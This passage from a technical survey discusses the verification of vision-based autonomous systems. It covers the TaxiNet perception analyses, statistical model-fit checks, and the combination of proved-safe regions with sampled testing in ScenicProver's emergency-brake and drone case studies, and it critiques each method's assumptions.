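These figures are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90 per cent probability of starting on the centre line and heading straight. The last row is calculated as if the light could change between bright and dark at every step. The resulting failure probability is ten times the one for good light and little more than half the one for the dark, so it is misleading for both conditions.

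Watson and colleagues took 79.56 seconds to calculate a summary of each lighting condition, and could then combine the summaries in any order almost instantly. They also proved a bound for sequences that are unknown in advance. If each period ends in failure with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and the aircraft's possible states at the end of each period still meet the conditions for the next, then the probability of failure over $k$ periods is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 5 per cent, the bound for ten periods is about 40 per cent.

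The separate tables make the assumption about lighting explicit, but only because somebody thought to divide the images by lighting. Rain, snow or worn paint could cause similar differences within each group. The assumption most likely to be false in both studies is that the images represent what the camera will record in operation.

### Mistakes that the network is allowed to make

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided relying on images by assuming nothing about the network and calculating which estimates it would have to produce for the aircraft to stay safe. This method automatically finds a weakest assumption, in this case about perception.

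The program starts from a model of the controller and the aircraft in which perception can output any estimate. It marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, works backwards to find the estimates that lead to them, and forbids those estimates.

The result tolerates many errors. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre and heading further right, so it has to turn left. The network is allowed to report this correctly, but it is also allowed to report that the aircraft is in the centre and heading right, or on the right and heading straight, because all three reports make the controller turn left. Boeing has used such conditions to help specify what the network must do, since the required behaviour of a learned component is usually difficult to specify.

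With three bands across the taxiway, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99 states, and the calculation took 0.08 seconds. With 101 bands, the model has 92,709 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

The same conditions can serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the network's estimate violates them. In the model, the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway or turns too far. However, the probability that the monitor stops it approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, so the aircraft may not get to the runway. This probability rises more slowly when the network is more accurate.

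Another weakness is that this approach, although it needs no assumption about images, depends heavily on the assumption that the aircraft moves exactly as in the model. The monitor receives only the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position. The commands follow from those estimates, and the model specifies exactly how the aircraft responds to each command, so the monitor can in effect calculate the true position from the starting point and every command since. It has 7 states for three bands and 301 for 101 bands, exactly one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A gust of wind or a slippery patch would be enough to make the calculated position wrong.

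### Testing whether a model still fits

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, returned to error probabilities and added a check for use in a new environment. They have not applied their method to TaxiNet, but it addresses the problem that the dark images exposed. It has three steps:

1. Record the perception system's errors in one environment, and calculate a range for each error probability instead of a single value.
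2. Use PRISM to find the lowest probability of success that any values within these ranges allow.
3. Record errors in the new environment, and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old ranges.

In the last step, which uses Bayesian statistics, a program draws many sets of error probabilities that are plausible given the new data and counts how many lie entirely within the ranges. If 70 per cent do, one can be 70 per cent confident that the old guarantee still applies. For TaxiNet, ranges calculated from the bright images would probably exclude the error rates in the dark ones, so the check would reject the model.

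Wider ranges are more likely to cover the new environment, but they also lower the guaranteed probability of success, because PRISM calculates it from the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee becomes more conservative, as it does with a cautious braking limit.

In one test, an invented task, an agent had to reach a point without hitting a wall, using a noisy estimate of the point's location. The model had 576 tiles and took about two minutes to build. From the starting corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 69 per cent. The agent succeeded in every simulated attempt in the unchanged environment, so the bound was far too low. In a separate comparison, a finer grid with tiles half as wide raised the guarantee from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

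The check distinguished unchanged environments from changed ones in every reported case. Confidence in the fit was between 65 and 78 per cent in four unchanged environments and zero in ten where the researchers had shifted the noise. But these ten were easy cases, in which the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the model still covered those environments.

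They also tested a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, using a vision network to estimate its position. This model had 1,008 tiles and took about five minutes to build. Analysis with PRISM gave a guaranteed success probability of 99.91 per cent from two situations in which the car was already moving fast towards the goal.

The confidence figures are medians over all the tiles, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them, and an agent could fail in exactly those tiles. Peper and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee for the most cautious version of the check, which uses the worst tile. They preferred the median because tiles with little new data would otherwise make the confidence extremely low. In practice, the assumption most likely to be false is that a model that fits typical situations also fits the ones that matter for safety.

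### The analyses compared

The running times below are for different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Analysis | State space | Running time | Result | Assumption most likely to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X proof (Jeannin and colleagues) | Continuous motion, compared with tables of 698,819 and 38,053,125 points | Hundreds of hours of human work | Parts of the table proved safe, and counterexamples in others | The intruder flies straight on |
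| ACAS X simulations (Kochenderfer and colleagues' encounter models) | Continuous motion of two aircraft | Grows with the number of encounters | A risk ratio, but little chance of finding very rare faults | Future encounters resemble the radar records |
| TaxiNet with an image generator (Katz and colleagues) | 16,384 cells | Not reported | Stays on the runway from most starting states, and near the centre within 16 seconds from headings within 10 degrees | The generator can produce every relevant image |
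| TaxiNet with a table of errors (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | 5 positions and 3 headings | Under 0.1 seconds, but over two hours for confidence intervals beyond 4 steps | About a 46% chance of failure within 29 moves | The images represent those in operation |
| TaxiNet with separate lighting conditions (Watson and colleagues) | A similar grid, with one table of errors for each condition | 79.56 seconds | 3.0% chance of failure in bright light, 55.1% in the dark | Lighting is the only condition that matters |
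| Requirements for TaxiNet's estimates (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | 99 to 92,709 states | 0.08 to 82 seconds | Safe with a monitor, which eventually stops the aircraft | The aircraft moves exactly as in the model |
| Unified method, not tested on TaxiNet (Peper and colleagues) | 576 and 1,008 tiles | 2 and 5 minutes to build the models | Recognised all ten large shifts | A good fit in the median tile is enough |

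## Proving one region safe and sampling the rest

In the ACAS X studies, the proof could expose a dangerous advisory however rare it was, and the simulations could estimate how often encounters end badly. He and colleagues propose a way to combine these two kinds of result in one claim about residual risk. The tester chooses a set of scenarios $\Omega$, the verified region, and proves that the system never fails in it. Sampling then has to bound only the risk that remains outside:

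$$f(x) = 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in \Omega, \qquad P(x \notin \Omega)\times P(\text{failure} \mid x \notin \Omega) < \theta$$

Suppose the region proven safe holds 99 per cent of all scenarios and the total risk has to be below 5 in 10 million. All failures must then come from the other 1 per cent, so the failure rate there has to be below 5 in 100,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 60,000 tests in that 1 per cent, instead of 6 million across all scenarios.

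| Share of scenarios in the region | Failure rate allowed outside | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 in 10 million | 6 million |
| 90% | 5 in a million | 600,000 |
| 99% | 5 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 99.9% | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 |

To find 60,000 scenarios outside the region, the tester may still have to draw 6 million. But drawing a scenario's opening situation takes much less computation than simulating what follows. If the opening situation shows whether a scenario is in the region, the tester can skip simulating the 5.94 million that are.

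### What Theorem 2 proves

In Theorem 2, He and colleagues state that splitting off a safe region can reduce the overall error of the risk estimate. Their proof compares the three errors from Theorem 1 before and after the split.

Both model errors stay exactly the same. The system never fails in the region, so a simulator that gets the frequency of those scenarios wrong was not distorting the risk in the first place. Only the sampling error falls. If the share of scenarios outside the region is $1/\alpha$, then $n$ tests there are worth $\alpha n$ tests drawn from all scenarios. With $R$ for the simulated risk, the proof states the improvement as

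$$\left|R - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} f(x_i)\right| < \left|R - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\right|$$

The inequality does not always hold, because both sides depend on which scenarios the tester happens to draw. If the risk is 1 in 100 and a tester finds exactly one failure in 100 tests, the error is zero and no larger sample can improve on it. For rare failures the inequality is usually false. With a risk of 1 in 10 million, 1,000 tests and 100,000 tests will both almost certainly contain no failure, and both estimates are then wrong by the same 1 in 10 million. The standard error, which measures the typical error, does fall by a factor of about $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is 10 for a region that holds 99 per cent of scenarios.

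The tester also has to multiply the failure rate outside the region by the share of scenarios outside it. Theorem 1 omits this factor from its average, but the proof of Theorem 2 includes it. That proof relies on the share being about the same in the simulator as in reality. If the simulator puts 1 per cent of scenarios outside the region but the true share is 3 per cent, 60,000 passed tests support a bound of 1.5 in a million, three times the target.

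This mistake is easy to detect. Among 10,000 recorded scenarios, engineers would find about 300 outside the region instead of the 100 that the simulator predicts, and they can count these without waiting for a crash. The region does not reduce the model errors by itself, but it lets engineers ignore inaccuracies inside it and spend their time on modelling the remaining 1 per cent.

### When the region's assumptions fail

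The theorem takes it for granted that the system is safe everywhere in the region. In operation, the proof's assumptions will sometimes be false. If $q$ is the probability that a scenario counts as part of the region but violates one of these assumptions, then

$$\text{residual risk} \le q + P(x \notin \Omega)\times P(\text{failure} \mid x \notin \Omega)$$

With a $q$ of 1 in a million, the bound is already twice the target of 5 in 10 million, even if the system never fails outside the region. He and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their supplement that violated assumptions leave some risk, and they want testing to find it, but a tester who skips every scenario in the region will not find the risk there.

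If the region is defined through the assumptions, so that any scenario in which the leader brakes harder than 8 m/s² lies outside it, then $q$ is zero for this assumption. But the tester can no longer recognise the region from the opening situation, because the hard stop comes later. The simulator also has to produce hard stops as often as real traffic does, so the original problem remains as model error.

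Measuring $q$ can take more data than proving the region safe saves. Showing that $q$ is below 1 in 10 million requires about 30 million recorded scenarios without a violation. That leaves 4 in 10 million for the risk outside the region, and showing that the risk is within this limit takes 75,000 tests. If each result has 95 per cent confidence, the combined result is guaranteed only 90 per cent confidence.

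Still, recordings are much easier to collect than tests of the finished system. Recordings of ordinary traffic are enough for an assumption about how hard other cars brake. They remain valid when the manufacturer updates its software, but the manufacturer has to run the 75,000 tests again.

A mistake in the proof or in the program that checks it would also make the region unsafe. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes up Littlewood's idea of "possibly perfect" software, which lets an assessor give a probability that software is imperfect despite a formal proof. Rushby (2010), in *What Does V&V Achieve?*, describes the most cautious way to use this probability. It assumes that imperfect software always fails, so the probability of imperfection is an upper limit on the probability of failure. Adding the whole of $q$ to the risk follows the same logic, although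 $q$ is a frequency and the probability of imperfection expresses how much an assessor trusts a proof.

Both limits are too pessimistic if most violations are harmless. To count only the harmful ones, engineers have to test the system in scenarios that break the assumptions, inside the region as well as outside.

A second safety mechanism can also help. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) analyses systems with one component whose reliability is supported only by testing, and another simple enough that people can plausibly claim it is perfect. If either can bring the system to a safe state, an accident requires both to fail. A verified region does not give this protection by itself, because no other mechanism is guaranteed to work if the proof's assumptions fail.

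### Choosing the region

A good region contains common scenarios, because the number of tests it saves depends on its share of all scenarios. Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues had earlier used this preference in a method for ordinary computer programs, described in *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*. Their method samples paths through a program, calculates exactly how many inputs follow each sampled path, removes those inputs and samples again from the rest. Because it tends to sample common paths first, it tends to remove their inputs first.

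Filieri and colleagues give the example of a program with three inputs between 1 and 1,000 that fails only if all three are 500, which is one combination in a billion. Ordinary random sampling had not detected the failure after 20,000 samples. Their new method removes one common path, which eliminates 949 million combinations, and then the next, which eliminates another 50 million. The failure is now one combination in the remaining million. For the overall result, they weight the exact and sampled results by the share of inputs each covers, as in the combined scheme.

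In this example, a few simple conditions on the inputs describe each removed set, but the safe inputs of a neural network rarely have such a simple shape. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that listing all of a network's safe inputs is #P-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient exact method. The paper's approximate method draws 3,500 random points from a box of possible inputs and counts the box as safe if the network behaves safely at all of them. If the network behaves safely at only some, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

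The share of the safe inputs that this method is guaranteed to find depends on the number of inputs $d$:

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

Here $k$ measures the coarseness of the safe area, which must be divisible into boxes at least $k$ times as wide as the smallest box the program uses. For $k = 10$, the guaranteed share is 64 per cent with 2 inputs, 33 per cent with 5 and 0.7 per cent with 22. The actual results were much better. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, the method took about a minute to find that 64.7 per cent of the input space was safe, compared with an estimate of 67.6 per cent from a million random samples. For a collision avoidance network from the ACAS X family, it found 2,462 safe boxes that covered 97.5 per cent of the input space.

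These boxes would not be good enough for the combined scheme. We can be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 0.5 per cent of each box is unsafe, but that limit is 10,000 times the target of 5 in 10 million. The percentages also measure volume, so a box that fills half the space of possible inputs may contain very few of the inputs that occur in operation.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take into account how often inputs occur. Their program starts from a probability distribution of inputs, searches for safe and unsafe regions, prioritises the more probable ones and calculates a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. That range depends on having the right distribution. *From Global to Local* (2026), which certifies a region by sampling, likewise warns that its bounds apply to the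 distribution used for verification, not the one the system encounters in operation.

For a traffic scenario with thousands of variables, He et al. suggest describing the region with fewer, more meaningful variables, though this means "potentially excluding some corner cases". They also suggest using scenarios that fail verification to improve the proof method and so enlarge the region.

Reducing the number of variables can hide cases that break the proof's assumptions. Suppose a region consists of all scenarios with dry weather, a straight road and a leader at least 1.8 metres wide. A scenario in which the leader is a pickup being towed backwards at an angle can fall in this region, although the pickup's motion may break those assumptions. If such scenarios make up 1 in 500,000 and do break the assumptions, $q$ is at least 2 in a million, four times the target. Ordinary sampling could reveal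 the problem, but in the combined scheme the tester discards every such scenario as already proved safe.

### Contracts for an emergency brake

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a working tool that combines proofs and tests in this way. It divides a system into components and gives each one a contract, which states what the component guarantees under which assumptions. An engineer can support a contract with a proof, with simulated tests, or by assuming it holds with some probability. The tool then combines the contracts into one bound for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it.

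If two contracts hold with probability at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, whether or not their failures are related. The confidence levels multiply only if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

In the first case study, a simulated car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front, at speeds of up to 5.4 m/s. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer is assumed to guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer to guarantee the same accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera relies on machine learning and has no guarantee.

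When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera's output, because the median of three numbers never falls outside the range of any two of them. The proof therefore covers these conditions without any analysis of the camera's neural network. These conditions make up 35 per cent of the scenes, and the tool tests only the rest.

A proof shows that the control software meets its contract, which is to brake fully when the measured distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as specified with a probability of at least 99 per cent, which lowers the final bound by one percentage point. They also stated limits for the leader, which can slow by at most 0.9 m/s in one time step.

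### A drone in the wind

The second case study is a simulated drone that must fly along a wall without coming within 1 metre of the wall or the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception, a horizontal wind of at most 6 m/s, a crosswind of at most 5 m/s and a vertical wind of at most 2 m/s. Within these rated conditions, Vin and colleagues assume that position errors stay below 30 centimetres and that the drone follows its commands closely enough.

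The baseline in each case study used the same 8 hours of simulation without a verified region.

| | Emergency brake | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in the verified region | 35% | 53% |
| Simulations without the region | 4,153 | 1,752 |
| Simulations outside the region | 4,177 | 1,738 |
| Guaranteed success rate without the region | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Guaranteed success rate with the region | 94.59% | 99.81% |
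| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The drone never failed in simulation, so the upper bound on its failure rate depended only on the number of tests. The 1,738 simulations outside the region, plus 1,980 scenes that the tool counted as passed because of the proof, were equivalent to 3,718 ordinary tests. The bound therefore fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, as expected, since the region contains about half of the scenes.

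The result for the brake is harder to explain. Both the baseline and the analysis using the region tested whether the measured distance was accurate to 10 centimetres, not whether the car kept its distance, and derived the final bound from that. In the baseline, which sampled all scenes, the measurement was too inaccurate in 220 of 3,594 valid simulations, or 6.1 per cent. Outside the region, it was too inaccurate in 197 of 3,643, or 5.4 per cent. If the measurements inside the region were always accurate, the error rate for all scenes should have been about two thirds of the rate outside, or 3.6 per cent. Chance can hardly account for the difference between 3.6 and 6.1 per cent. Either the two sets of simulations differed in some other way, or the simulated sensors sometimes exceeded their guaranteed errors inside the region.

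Theorem 2 implies that a verified region should reduce only the sampling error. For the brake, the allowance for sampling error fell from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points, so the region explains only about half a point of the three-point gain. The rest comes from a lower observed error rate. Vin and colleagues also report that 15 minutes of testing with the region gave a better bound than 8 hours without it, but that comparison doesn't isolate the region's effect either. The drone results are better evidence for the method.

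Both bounds are far looser than a car or aircraft would need. At the drone's rate of about 1,740 simulations in 8 hours, supporting a failure rate below 5 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence would take about a year and a half on the same computer, even with 53 per cent of scenes proved safe. With 99 per cent proved safe, it would take less than two weeks. Enlarging the proved region is therefore worth a lot of work, and that work has become quicker. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the brake by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and checks the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, so it would reject an incorrect proof.

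Reusing tests could reduce the testing needed outside the region proved safe. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide complicated scenarios into simple ones, test each separately and combine the estimates with importance sampling. This gave accurate answers about combinations they had not simulated as a whole.

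### Implicit assumptions behind the contracts

ScenicProver lists every contract that an engineer has assumed, so a reader can see that the radar's accuracy is an assumption and ask for evidence, which would be the manufacturer's tests. If the manufacturer tested the radar only on ordinary cars and vans facing forwards, the guarantee depends on other vehicles reflecting radar similarly, but the contract mentions only their width.

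The share of scenes in the region also depends on a description of the environment. In both case studies, that description is a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. Whoever writes the program specifies how often it rains or how strong the wind is, and anyone can compare those numbers with weather records. If the engineers used a learned environment model instead, the share would depend on the recordings the model learned from.

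In the braking study, the simulated camera outputs the true distance plus a small random error. A real camera's errors can persist for many images in a row when its network misestimates the distance to an unusual vehicle. The proof holds inside the region even if the camera is inaccurate, but the tests outside it depend on how the simulator represents the camera. Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound only for the simulated system and leave the difference from the real system to future work.

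Whether two pieces of evidence are independent can also depend on an unstated assumption. Suppose one team tests the brakes and another tests the distance measurement, each with 99.9 per cent confidence. Multiplying the two gives 99.8 per cent. But if both teams used the same simulator, and it makes wet roads too grippy and rain too transparent, both results may be wrong for the same reason, which the multiplication does not account for.
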